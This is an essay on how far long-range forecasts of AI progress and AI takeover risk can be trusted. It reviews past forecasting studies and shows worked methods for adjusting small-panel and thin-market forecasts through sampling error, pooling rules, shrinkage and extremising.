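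One possible cause is that people are reluctant to give a very low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years to happen. The evidence is limited here too, since only 1,369 of the 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts were for more than five years ahead. A single event can also make many long-range forecasts wrong. Dillon expected the pandemic to have affected many predictions made in 2015, across many subjects.

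### A test over 25 years

Most old long-range forecasts don't help show whether short-term accuracy carries over to long-term questions. Luke Muehlhauser explained in a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy that many are too vague to judge and others depend on information that is secret, unreliable or lost.

Philip Tetlock collected long-range forecasts that were precise enough to score. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely each of 21 potential nuclear powers was to declare itself one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after 2022 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They compared the scores with those of an imaginary forecaster who knew in advance what share of the events would happen and gave every event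 that probability.

| Subject and horizon | Imaginary forecaster | Non-experts | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

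In forecasts over 25 years, nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later declared nuclear weapons and 9% to the others, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Knowledge that helped with the shorter forecasts therefore also helped with the longer ones, which is the best evidence so far that some skill carries over. Experts on borders, however, had no advantage over non-experts at any horizon, and errors on borders grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors on nuclear weapons.

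There are good reasons not to apply this evidence directly to AI. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, and only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear experts. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 points, so 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as calm.

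Their forecasts of nuclear war are more comparable to forecasts of AI risk. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and the non-experts gave it 13%. No war occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73 (lower is better). For the next hundred years, the two groups gave nearly the same forecasts, 40% and 42%, so relying on the group with the better short-term record would hardly have changed the long-term forecast.

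A forecaster who is right about the next five years can still make mistakes when extending the forecast. If the risk of some event is 10% in every five-year period, the risk over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people in the study who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than this calculation requires. The calculation assumes a constant risk, which few people expect of AI, so a long-term AI forecast also depends on a judgement about how the risk will change.

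### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

By September 2025, the organisers of the 2022 tournament could score 38 of what they now count as 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
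| Score reached on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. A year after the gold medal, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Dillon's correction for forecasts one to three years ahead would have made the forecasts less accurate, since it lowers the experts' 8.6% to below zero. Evidently, people can expect too much in general without expecting too much of AI.

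Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for instance expecting much cheaper hydrogen from renewable power. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of participants' forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

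The Institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so a reader can't use these accuracy records to choose between a low forecast of AI risk and a high one. This doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions, because nobody knows which long-term forecasts are right. Also, 38 questions on several subjects measure individual skill poorly, which would hide a modest correlation.

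A person's short-term forecasts can also be only loosely connected to their long-term conclusion. Tournament participants forecast computing costs, spending and efficiency, which are three of the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines. With the superforecasters' answers and Cotra's other assumptions, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. Some of their forecasts of computing costs and spending had already proved wrong when the Institute published that comparison, but it is hard to say how much this should change the 3.75%, because that figure evidently didn't come from the model.

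A later survey had more participants who expected rapid progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter and social media posts about AI, forecast where things would stand at the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

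| Measure | Shortly before or during the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
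| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did far better on benchmarks than the 2022 forecasters, but they were looking only a year ahead and knew about ChatGPT and its successors. They did worse on the wider effects of AI. The revenue baseline was out of date, but even someone who knew the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

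Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on short-term questions as those who expected them later. Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what the benchmarks mean. Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI, so correct benchmark forecasts can't show which of them is right.

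Like the 2022 tournament, surveys of AI researchers have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but 80,000 Hours notes that it could do so by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023. Metaculus's median date for general AI was about 50 years away in 2020 but only four years away by October 2026. The 2020 forecast wasn't necessarily bad, since surprising news can justify a large change, but the shift shows that a site's long-range forecast can change greatly within six years.

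In 2023 and 2024, well-known forecasters mostly moved their AGI dates earlier, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). In 2025 they mostly moved them later, and in 2026 earlier again. Everyone in that collection who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

### The June 2026 panel

The Institute also runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, gives answers collected between 20 April and 11 May. The question was whether, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that:

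- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. The experts' median year, assuming it happens by then, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

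The year 2050 is therefore not when experts think AGI becomes more likely than not. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people.)

The update gives no earlier medians for this question, so it doesn't show how far the panel's dates have moved. It also reports changes in AI's expected impact by 2040, measured on the writer Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The changes are small, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

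The panel's short-term forecasts became outdated much faster. METR measures software tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and finds the longest ones that AI completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

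For eight-hour tasks, the median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. By December 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though "often" may not mean 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, benchmark results had already outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations in its late-2025 survey.

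### Why long-dated markets correct themselves poorly

A badly wrong market price can last for years because correcting it ties up money. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if some event happens, the platform pays no interest, and traders can't resell early. A trader thinks the event has a 5% chance of happening and could earn 5% a year elsewhere, which would turn a dollar into 1.05¹⁰ = $1.63 over the ten years.

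- Buying "yes" at a price of p returns 5 cents on average. It beats the other investment only if 0.05 is more than 1.63 × p, so p has to be below 3.1 cents.
- Buying "no" costs 1 − p and returns 95 cents on average. It beats the other investment only if 0.95 is more than 1.63 × (1 − p), so p has to be above 41.7 cents.

A trader who believes the probability is 5% gains nothing by correcting any price between about 3% and 42%. One who believes it is 45% would ignore any price between 28% and 66%. A market at 30% could therefore stay there even if half of its traders believed 5% and the other half 45%.

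The width of the range depends only on the interest rate and the time. With T years to go, it is 1 − 1/1.05^T:

| Years until resolution | Prices that a trader who believes 5% would leave alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% to 9.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% to 21.8% |
| 10 | 3.1% to 41.7% |
| 24 | 1.6% to 70.5% |

Interest on stakes narrows the range. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket introduced similar rewards for some long-dated markets in 2025. If a platform paid 4% a year for all ten years, the range would shrink to between 4.5% and 13.7%. But platforms can change their rates, so traders can't count on that interest for ten years. Manifold's stakes are play money, which can't earn bank interest, but traders can still use it on questions that resolve sooner.

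Being able to sell early also helps if the trader expects others to come to the same view within a year or two. The trader is then betting on other people's opinions as well as on the event.

The calculation shows which errors traders have no reason to correct, but it doesn't measure the actual errors. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) notes that an earlier model of this cost predicts errors of more than 30 percentage points for contracts two years from resolution with true chances of 5% or 95%, and calls errors that large implausible.

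Real market prices show a milder version of the problem. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket were too close to 50% when resolution was far off. In political markets, some of this error remains even a week before resolution, when a price of 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 83%. The good overall calibration reported in *The knowability of the future* can hide errors of this kind.

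### Bets that nobody can collect

On a contract about human extinction, "yes" is worthless to someone trading for profit, because nobody would be alive to collect. "No" pays $1 in every future where the trader can spend it. If the contract has ten years to go and the trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere, that dollar is worth 61 cents today, so buying "no" makes sense only when "yes" costs more than 39 cents. Below that price, the trader has no reason to buy either side, whether they think the risk is 0.1% or 30%. If the platform paid full interest, buying "no" would be profitable at almost any price, and the price of "yes" would fall towards zero.

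Two people can try to avoid this by having the optimist pay first. The pessimist might receive $100 now and repay $200 in ten years if humanity survives. But $100 of savings invested at 5% would grow to only $163 in that time, so a pessimist who wants to spend $100 now would do better to spend the savings. The offer appeals mainly to people who have no savings and can't borrow more cheaply, so the terms they accept depend on their finances as well as their beliefs.

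### Scoring people before the outcome is known

*Reciprocal scoring* rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. If both groups try to find the truth, and neither knows how the other might go wrong, each person's best prediction of the other group's median should be close to their own best estimate of the answer. The organisers can pay prizes within weeks, even for a question about 2100.

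The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it also rewards people for predicting a shared mistake. Someone who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group to say 0.4% scores better by answering 0.4%. In the 2022 tournament, the participants with the best reciprocal scores also gave the lowest probabilities of AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's staff offered this as a reason to give the superforecasters' low numbers more weight, because reciprocal accuracy may go with real accuracy. That argument may be partly circular, because if most of the other group gives low forecasts, people who also expect low risk will probably find its median easier to guess.

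Another substitute is to let a future panel decide, as in the June 2026 question about AGI. This avoids arguments over a single judge, but participants have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. The answers are also easy to misreport. In the panel's first survey, experts estimated what share of panelists would later choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030, and their average answer for one description was 23%. Someone who answers 23% might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose that description, or might be certain that 23% of the panel will. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented such answers as ordinary probabilities, then corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

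Tetlock and colleagues suggest that opposing camps agree in advance which near-term events would count for or against each side, and by how much. For example, a sceptic and a worried expert could each write down how they would change their forecasts for 2100 if AI took over most office work by 2030. This does not score the 2100 forecasts, but it prevents both sides from deciding afterwards that whatever happened supports them.

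### Questions due by 2030

A question is most informative when the two groups give very different answers and both outcomes are plausible. One of the tournament's most prominent questions is lopsided by that standard. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result favours the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it favours the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. If the groups had answered 30% and 70%, either outcome would favour one of them by about 2.3 to 1.

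A better test comes at the end of 2027. Lifland and five colleagues put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The June 2026 panel's experts gave a similar milestone only about a 20% chance by 2039, so their figure for 2027 must be far lower. If it is 2%, AI reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 would favour Lifland's group by at least 17 to 1. Missing it would favour the experts by between 1.5 and 2.8 to 1, which is modest evidence but much more than a "no" from Bostrom would provide.

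The date AI reaches METR's eight-hour milestone will also help, because superforecasters expected it in 2028 and experts in 2030. But that date can't settle disagreements about what benchmarks mean. The tournament's questions about the share of people in work in rich countries and software's share of the US economy address that dispute more directly, because they test whether more capable AI changes the economy as quickly as its test scores suggest.

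The tournament's climate questions for 2030, together with its AI questions, will show whether the people who forecast well two or three years ahead also did so over about eight years. The Institute plans to check whether those who do well over the longer period hold different views about existential risk. If they do, readers would for the first time have a reason based on measured accuracy to prefer one side's forecasts for 2100, though that accuracy would come from questions with horizons a tenth as long.

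## How a reader can adjust a forecast set by few people

Readers can't correct a long-term AI forecast using the forecasters' record on similar questions until the questions due by 2030 resolve. But they can estimate how much the forecast depends on who was asked and how their answers were pooled, and then decide how far to move it towards another estimate. Samotsvety's forecast of a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 is a convenient example because the team published its number of forecasters (11), their lowest and highest answers (3% and 91.5%) and its pooling rule.

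### Step one: sampling error

A reader can first estimate how far apart the eleven people's answers were. On the log-odds scale, the lowest answer, 3%, is −3.48 and the highest, 91.5%, is 2.38, a gap of about 5.85. In random groups of eleven from a bell curve, the gap between the lowest and highest averages 3.17 standard deviations, so the standard deviation here is about 5.85/3.17, or 1.85. This estimate could easily be off by a quarter, because it uses only two of the eleven answers.

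Dividing 1.85 by √11 gives a standard error of 0.56 for the average. The usual 95% band extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of −1.10 (the log-odds of 25%), from −2.19 to −0.01, or about 10% to 50% in probability. If the eleven were a random draw from all the people the team might have recruited, the average of that pool would plausibly lie in this band.

The figure is even rougher because the calculation treats 25% as a plain average of all eleven answers, but Samotsvety dropped the lowest and highest before pooling.

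The band also shows only the minimum uncertainty, because the spread doesn't reflect errors that everyone shares. Suppose all eleven people accepted a mistaken argument that raised each person's log-odds by 1. The gap between the lowest and highest answers would still be 5.85, and the band would be just as wide but centered on the wrong number. The variance formula for correlated forecasters can account for this shared error. If r is the correlation between people's errors, the error variance of the aggregate becomes 1.85² × [r/(1 − r) + 1/11].

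| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the aggregate | 95% band around 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 10% to 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 6% to 63% |
| 0.3 | 1.78 | 2% to 82% |

Nobody has measured r for AI questions, but these eleven panelists had discussed the same report over several meetings, so an r of 0 is hard to believe. If r is 0.3, the panel's answer rules out almost nothing.

### Step two: leaving people out and changing the rule

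Samotsvety didn't publish its individual answers, but the highest and lowest are enough to work out how much one person could change the result. The geometric mean of odds is about 27% with all eleven people included. It would be 21% without the person at 91.5%, and 32% without the person at 3%. Leaving out anybody else would change it by less, so one person can shift the result by at most about six points, which is much less than the sampling error.

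The pooling rule can matter far more. The 21 superforecasters who reviewed Joe Carlsmith's report for Good Judgment in September 2022 have their individual answers in a public table, so anyone can pool them again. Three answers weren't single numbers ("less than 1%", "well below .5%" and "20% or around 0%"). The other 18 give these results for the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070:

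| Pooling rule | Result | Lowest and highest result with one person left out |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.25% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| Mean | 2.6% | 1.9% to 2.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds, without the one answer of 0% | 0.17% | 0.13% to 0.34% |
| Geometric mean of odds, with answers below 0.01% raised to 0.01% | 0.34% | 0.27% to 0.42% |

The mean is about ten times the median, and the five people who answered 5% or more account for 94% of the mean. Two of those five gave overall answers far above the product of their own probabilities for the six steps. One answered 15% when the product was 0.4%, and the other answered 5% when the product was 0.007%. Using the products instead would lower the mean to 1.5% but the median only to 0.2%.

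The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness, because a single answer of exactly 0% makes the aggregate 0% whatever the other 17 people think. The organiser therefore has to exclude or raise that answer. Two other people gave probabilities below one in ten million, and the result changes by a factor of two depending on whether such answers are taken literally.

This panel's forecast depends far more on the rule the organiser chose for combining the answers than on which one person is missing. A reader who sees only "0.3%" should know that the same answers also support 2.6%, which is the better figure if one of the participants is right and there's no way to tell which.

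### Step three: shrinking towards a starting estimate

The third step is to combine the panel's forecast with a starting estimate, which is what the reader would have believed without the panel. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls an uncertain estimate towards a steadier one. The reader chooses a weight w for the panel, then adds w times the panel's log-odds to (1 − w) times the starting log-odds.

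If a reader starts with an estimate of 5% (log-odds of −2.94) and gives a forecast of 25% (log-odds of −1.10) a weight of 0.5, the adjusted log-odds are 0.5 × (−1.10) + 0.5 × (−2.94) = −2.02, or about 12%. With a weight of 0.7, the adjusted estimate is about 16%.

The weight need not be a guess. Suppose the panel misses the best possible forecast by an error with variance v, the starting estimate misses it by an error with variance τ², and the two errors are unrelated. The error of the combination then has variance

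w²v + (1 − w)²τ²

This is smallest when wv = (1 − w)τ², which gives

w = τ²/(τ² + v)

The panel gets more weight when its error is small or the reader's starting estimate is uncertain. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) derives the same rule for K repeated forecasts, as Kτ²/(Kτ² + σ²). This formula sets v to σ²/K, which treats the forecasts as independent, so a reader adjusting a human panel should use the larger variances from step one.

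A reader who starts at 5% and is 95% sure that the best possible forecast lies between about 0.4% and 42% has a τ² of roughly 1.78. If the panelists' errors are independent, the panel's weight is 0.85 and the adjusted forecast is 20%. A correlation of 0.1 between their errors lowers the weight to about 0.7, and a correlation of 0.3 lowers it to 0.5. The two weights in the example therefore correspond to mild and moderate shared error.

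The evidence that such adjustments improve accuracy is mixed and comes from short-term questions. *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* describes a method that treats unusually wide disagreement as noise instead of evidence. On forecasts from the US intelligence agencies' tournament, its Brier score was around 20% better than that of simple averaging, almost entirely because of better calibration. But when Murphy tested shrinking an AI system's repeated forecasts towards 50% on 400 questions, leaving them unchanged worked best. In both tests, known outcomes could guide the adjustment, which isn't yet possible for a forecast about 2100.

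### Who would dispute the starting estimate

The 5% comes from Carlsmith's original report, and Carlsmith soon moved away from it. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* notes that he raised it to more than 10% a year later. Other people would start somewhere else entirely:

| Starting estimate | Whose view it resembles | 25% becomes, with weight 0.5 | With weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Good Judgment's panel, September 2022 | 3% | 8% |
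| 1% | Good Judgment's panel, May 2023 | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | Carlsmith's original report | 12% | 16% |
| 10% | Carlsmith a year later (at least) | 16% | 19% |
| 35% | Eli Lifland of Samotsvety | 30% | 28% |

Two readers who both give the panel's forecast a weight of 0.5 can end up at 3% and 30% if they start from different estimates. The starting estimate largely determines the result, so anyone who publishes an adjusted forecast should publish the starting estimate too.

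More discussion doesn't necessarily settle which forecast a reader should start from. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares Carlsmith's answers with the superforecasters' 2023 medians. They gave a 5% chance that misaligned AI would disempower humanity if the earlier steps had happened, and he gave 40%. They gave a 40% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe, and he gave 95%. He wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards their forecasts.

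The calculation also assumes that the panel's errors are unrelated to the errors in the starting estimate. That is doubtful for the 5% estimate, because most of Samotsvety's members had read the report it comes from. It is even more doubtful for Lifland's 35%, because he was probably one of the eleven forecasters, so his answer would count twice. A better starting estimate would come from someone outside the panel's circle, or from the reader, who would write it down before seeing the panel's number. It should also refer to the same event as the panel's forecast. Carlsmith's 5% is for a catastrophe by 2070 and Samotsvety's 25% is for a takeover by 2100, so a starting estimate for Samotsvety's event would probably be somewhat above 5%.

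### When pushing a forecast away from 50% does harm

Some organisers do the opposite and extremise, which means moving the forecast closer to 0% or 100%. In the intelligence agencies' tournament, Atanasov and colleagues used the previous season's data to choose the power that sets how far the forecast moves. For their elite market, that power worked almost as well as the best one they could find afterwards (0.161 against 0.158).

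Extremising has two main justifications, and neither fits a small AI panel well. The first, in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end pull the average towards 50%. This doesn't happen to a median, which Good Judgment's panel used, and arguably not to an average of log-odds, which Samotsvety used.

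The second justification is that separate evidence adds up, as in the example of Obama's advisers. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) accept this but argue for pushing the forecast away from the base rate everyone started with, which may be far from 50%. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%, even though it is closer to 50%.

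In an example based on their model, two analysts start from a 10% default rate on loans, which they trust as much as if they had seen one default in ten loans. Each then examines ten new loans, finds three defaults, and forecasts (1 + 3)/20 = 20% for the next loan. If they examined different loans, the combined evidence is seven defaults in thirty, or 23%, so the right adjustment is upwards, away from 10%. Pushing the forecast away from 50% by raising its odds to the power of 1.5 would wrongly lower it from 20% to 11%, almost back to the starting rate.

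If the two had examined the same ten loans, the right answer would be 20%, with no adjustment. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that shared information usually weakens the case for extremising and can reverse it.

The choice of reference point also matters in real data. Of 899 resolved Metaculus questions, 36% resolved "yes". Averaging the log-odds gave a Brier score of 0.116 with no adjustment, 0.111 after a push away from 50%, and 0.106 after a push away from 36%. (The last score is slightly flattering, because nobody knew the 36% until the questions had resolved.)

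Extremising Samotsvety's 25% with a power of 1.5 gives 16% if the forecast is pushed away from 50%, and 46% if it is pushed away from 5%. Not extremising is the safest course, because there are no resolved takeover questions to show which starting point is better, and because the panel had read the same report.

### Reading a thin market

A market price needs different checks, because traders don't publish what they believe. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) observes that prediction markets stay thin except on prominent questions, because money goes to the questions that get attention. A reader can usually look up the open offers behind a price on Polymarket and Kalshi.

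Suppose a contract on an AI milestone last traded at 30 cents. The highest offer to buy is 22 cents, and sellers are offering 40 contracts at 30 cents, 60 at 33 and 200 at 36.

Because of the gap between the offers, this market's forecast is better described as "22% to 30%" than as "30%". Even that range may be too narrow, because many moderate opinions never appear as offers, as Hassoun notes in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets* (2026). The gap can also widen before a major announcement, when posting offers is riskier, even if nobody has changed their mind.

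**The cost of a five-point move.** Buying the 40 contracts at 30 cents and the 60 at 33 costs $31.80, and leaves 36 cents as the lowest offer to sell. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) splits such a cost into what the contracts would cost at the quoted price, here $30, and the extra paid for using up the cheaper offers, here $1.80. The reader should repeat the sum for a move downwards, which may be cheaper. (On a platform with an automated market maker, the pricing formula gives the cost.)

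The useful number is how many accounts traded in the past month, because *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) points out that a distortion can survive when few informed traders oppose it.

Comparing the forecast with another platform's price helps only if both contracts have the same deadline and the same test for AGI. Even then, the prices may agree only because somebody trades on both sites whenever they differ. A reader can also compare contracts with different deadlines, since AGI before 2028 can't be more likely than AGI before 2030. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) lists the splitting of money across such related contracts as a weakness of these markets.

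If $32 can move the price and only two or three accounts have traded this month, a reader can sensibly treat the price as one person's forecast. When people disagree as widely as Samotsvety's members did, the 95% band around one person's forecast of 30% runs from about 1% to 94%. The band should be much narrower for a market on next month's model release, because people disagree less about it and somebody may already know the answer.

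Passing these checks doesn't prove that a price is accurate. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) predicts that professional traders will improve the terms on which others can trade before they improve the forecasts. For contracts that resolve years from now, the reader should also check whether the platform pays interest, because without it nobody has a reason to correct prices within a wide range. In July 2026, Polymarket paid 3.25% a year on qualifying markets, according to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026).

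### Pooling dates

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also need care, because averaging years and averaging probabilities can give very different answers. Suppose one person gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and 90% by 2040, while another gives it 10% by 2040 and 50% by 2100. The average of their median years, 2030 and 2100, is 2065. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a 50% chance by 2040, which makes the median year 2040.

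Averaging forecasters' probabilities of AGI by a given year is usually better than averaging their median years. It estimates how likely AGI is by that year, which is what people mostly need to know. It also works when some forecasters have no median year because they doubt AGI will ever arrive.

Epoch AI's January 2023 review of AI timelines combined five models of AI progress, with median years of 2052, 2064, after 2100 (twice) and after 3000. Averaging the models' probabilities, weighted by how plausible the staff found each model, gave a median of 2089. A weighted average of the median years would be at least 2102, and how much later depends on the exact year behind "after 3000". If that year were 10,000, the average would be later than 2300, even though the model had a weight of only 3%.

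When the sources mostly agree, the method of combining them hardly matters. Epoch AI also combined five forecasts based on judgement, from Samotsvety, Metaculus, a survey of AI researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. Their medians ranged from 2039 to 2060. Both methods give a combined median of 2045.

To shrink a date, a reader can apply step three to the probability for each of several years. Samotsvety's forecast in that review was 28% by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. One possible starting estimate is a model that treats AI research as a long series of failed attempts and knows little else. It gave 6%, 11% and 20%. With a weight of 0.7 on Samotsvety, the results are 18%, 42% and 74%, and the median moves from 2043 to some time after 2050. Starting from Metaculus's forecast of the time would leave the figure for 2050 at 61%. (These numbers are nearly four years old and only illustrate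 the method.)

### How Epoch AI weighted rival forecasts

Epoch AI gave Samotsvety's few forecasters more weight than 738 researchers. It set these weights by averaging the judgements of eight staff members, who also weighted the five models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions were to be right.

The staff disagreed a great deal about how to weight the forecasts. They gave Cotra's personal forecast weights from 0.05 to 0.47, and Samotsvety's from 0.24 to 0.55. These differences had almost no effect on the pooled result for the judgement-based forecasts. The pooled chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 is between 54% and 59% with the staff members' weights, and 53% with equal weights. The weighted average for the models ranges from 16% to 41%, because one staff member gave a weight of 0.83 to Cotra's model, which had the highest probability for 2050, and another gave it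 only 0.14.

A reader can therefore save effort by first checking how much the sources differ. If they roughly agree, debating how to weight them is a waste of time, and the main risk is that they all share the same error.

Epoch AI pooled the model-based and judgement-based forecasts differently. It averaged the models' probabilities because each model rests on its own assumptions, so the overall probability is each model's prediction multiplied by the chance that the model is right, summed over all the models. For the judgement-based forecasts it used the geometric mean of odds, because each forecaster had already weighed everything they knew.

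The method did not correct for overlap between sources. Karnofsky's forecast drew on several of the models in the review, and Cotra had built one of them, so part of their combined weight of 0.29 came from counting the same work twice. A reader who repeats the exercise should give overlapping sources less combined weight than they would get if each were weighted on its own.

### Why a discount means a wider range

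A reader who learns that a forecast of AI takeover came from three people instead of eleven should be less sure of it in both directions, rather than treat takeover as less likely. Assuming Samotsvety's spread and independent errors, the band around 25% would widen from 10–50% to 4–73%.

The centre of the forecast moves only when the reader combines it with a starting estimate, and it moves towards that estimate. Someone who starts at 5% ends up below 25%, while Lifland, starting at 35%, would end up above it. People who worry less about an alarming forecast because the panel was small have usually assumed a low starting estimate without stating it.

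A reader who distrusts a panel's forecast of a date can also widen it, which raises the probability of both a very early and a very late arrival. Suppose the panel's forecast for AGI is a bell curve centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of ten years, which gives AGI about a 7% chance of arriving by 2030. If the reader doubles the standard deviation, that chance rises to about 23%.

Some real forecasts have needed this kind of correction. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2021) examines how best to combine professional forecasts of euro area inflation. From the 2008 recession onwards, the best combination tended to move probability from the centre of the range to its ends, because the forecasters had been too confident.

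A wide band also affects the best single number. In the example with a weight of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.3, the adjusted forecast is 12%, with a 95% band from 2% to 46%. The band extends much further above 12% than below it, so the average probability across it is about 15%. That average is the right number to multiply by the size of a possible loss.

The discount often won't change a decision. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 1%, it is worth taking at 25%, 12%, and even the 3% that comes from the most sceptical starting estimate in the table.

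### What publishers should disclose

Most of these calculations take a few minutes if the publisher provides the inputs, and are impossible otherwise. Samotsvety gave no individual answers, and its forecasters were too short of time to explain their reasons. Good Judgment's public table has each person's answer to every step and links to 17 of the 21 written reviews.

A panel or forecasting site should publish:

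- the exact question, with its deadline and the test for what counts as AGI or a catastrophe
- every current answer and its date, under pseudonyms if necessary, including what people said before any discussion
- the pooling rule, chosen before anyone saw the answers, and the results under the other common rules
- how the organiser chose the participants, and which reports and people they relied on.

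The equivalent information for a market is the best offers to buy and sell, the cost of moving the price five points up or down, the number of accounts that traded in the past month, and the date of the latest trade.

Even in one sentence, a journalist could write that eleven forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 3% to 91.5%, with a pooled figure of 25%.
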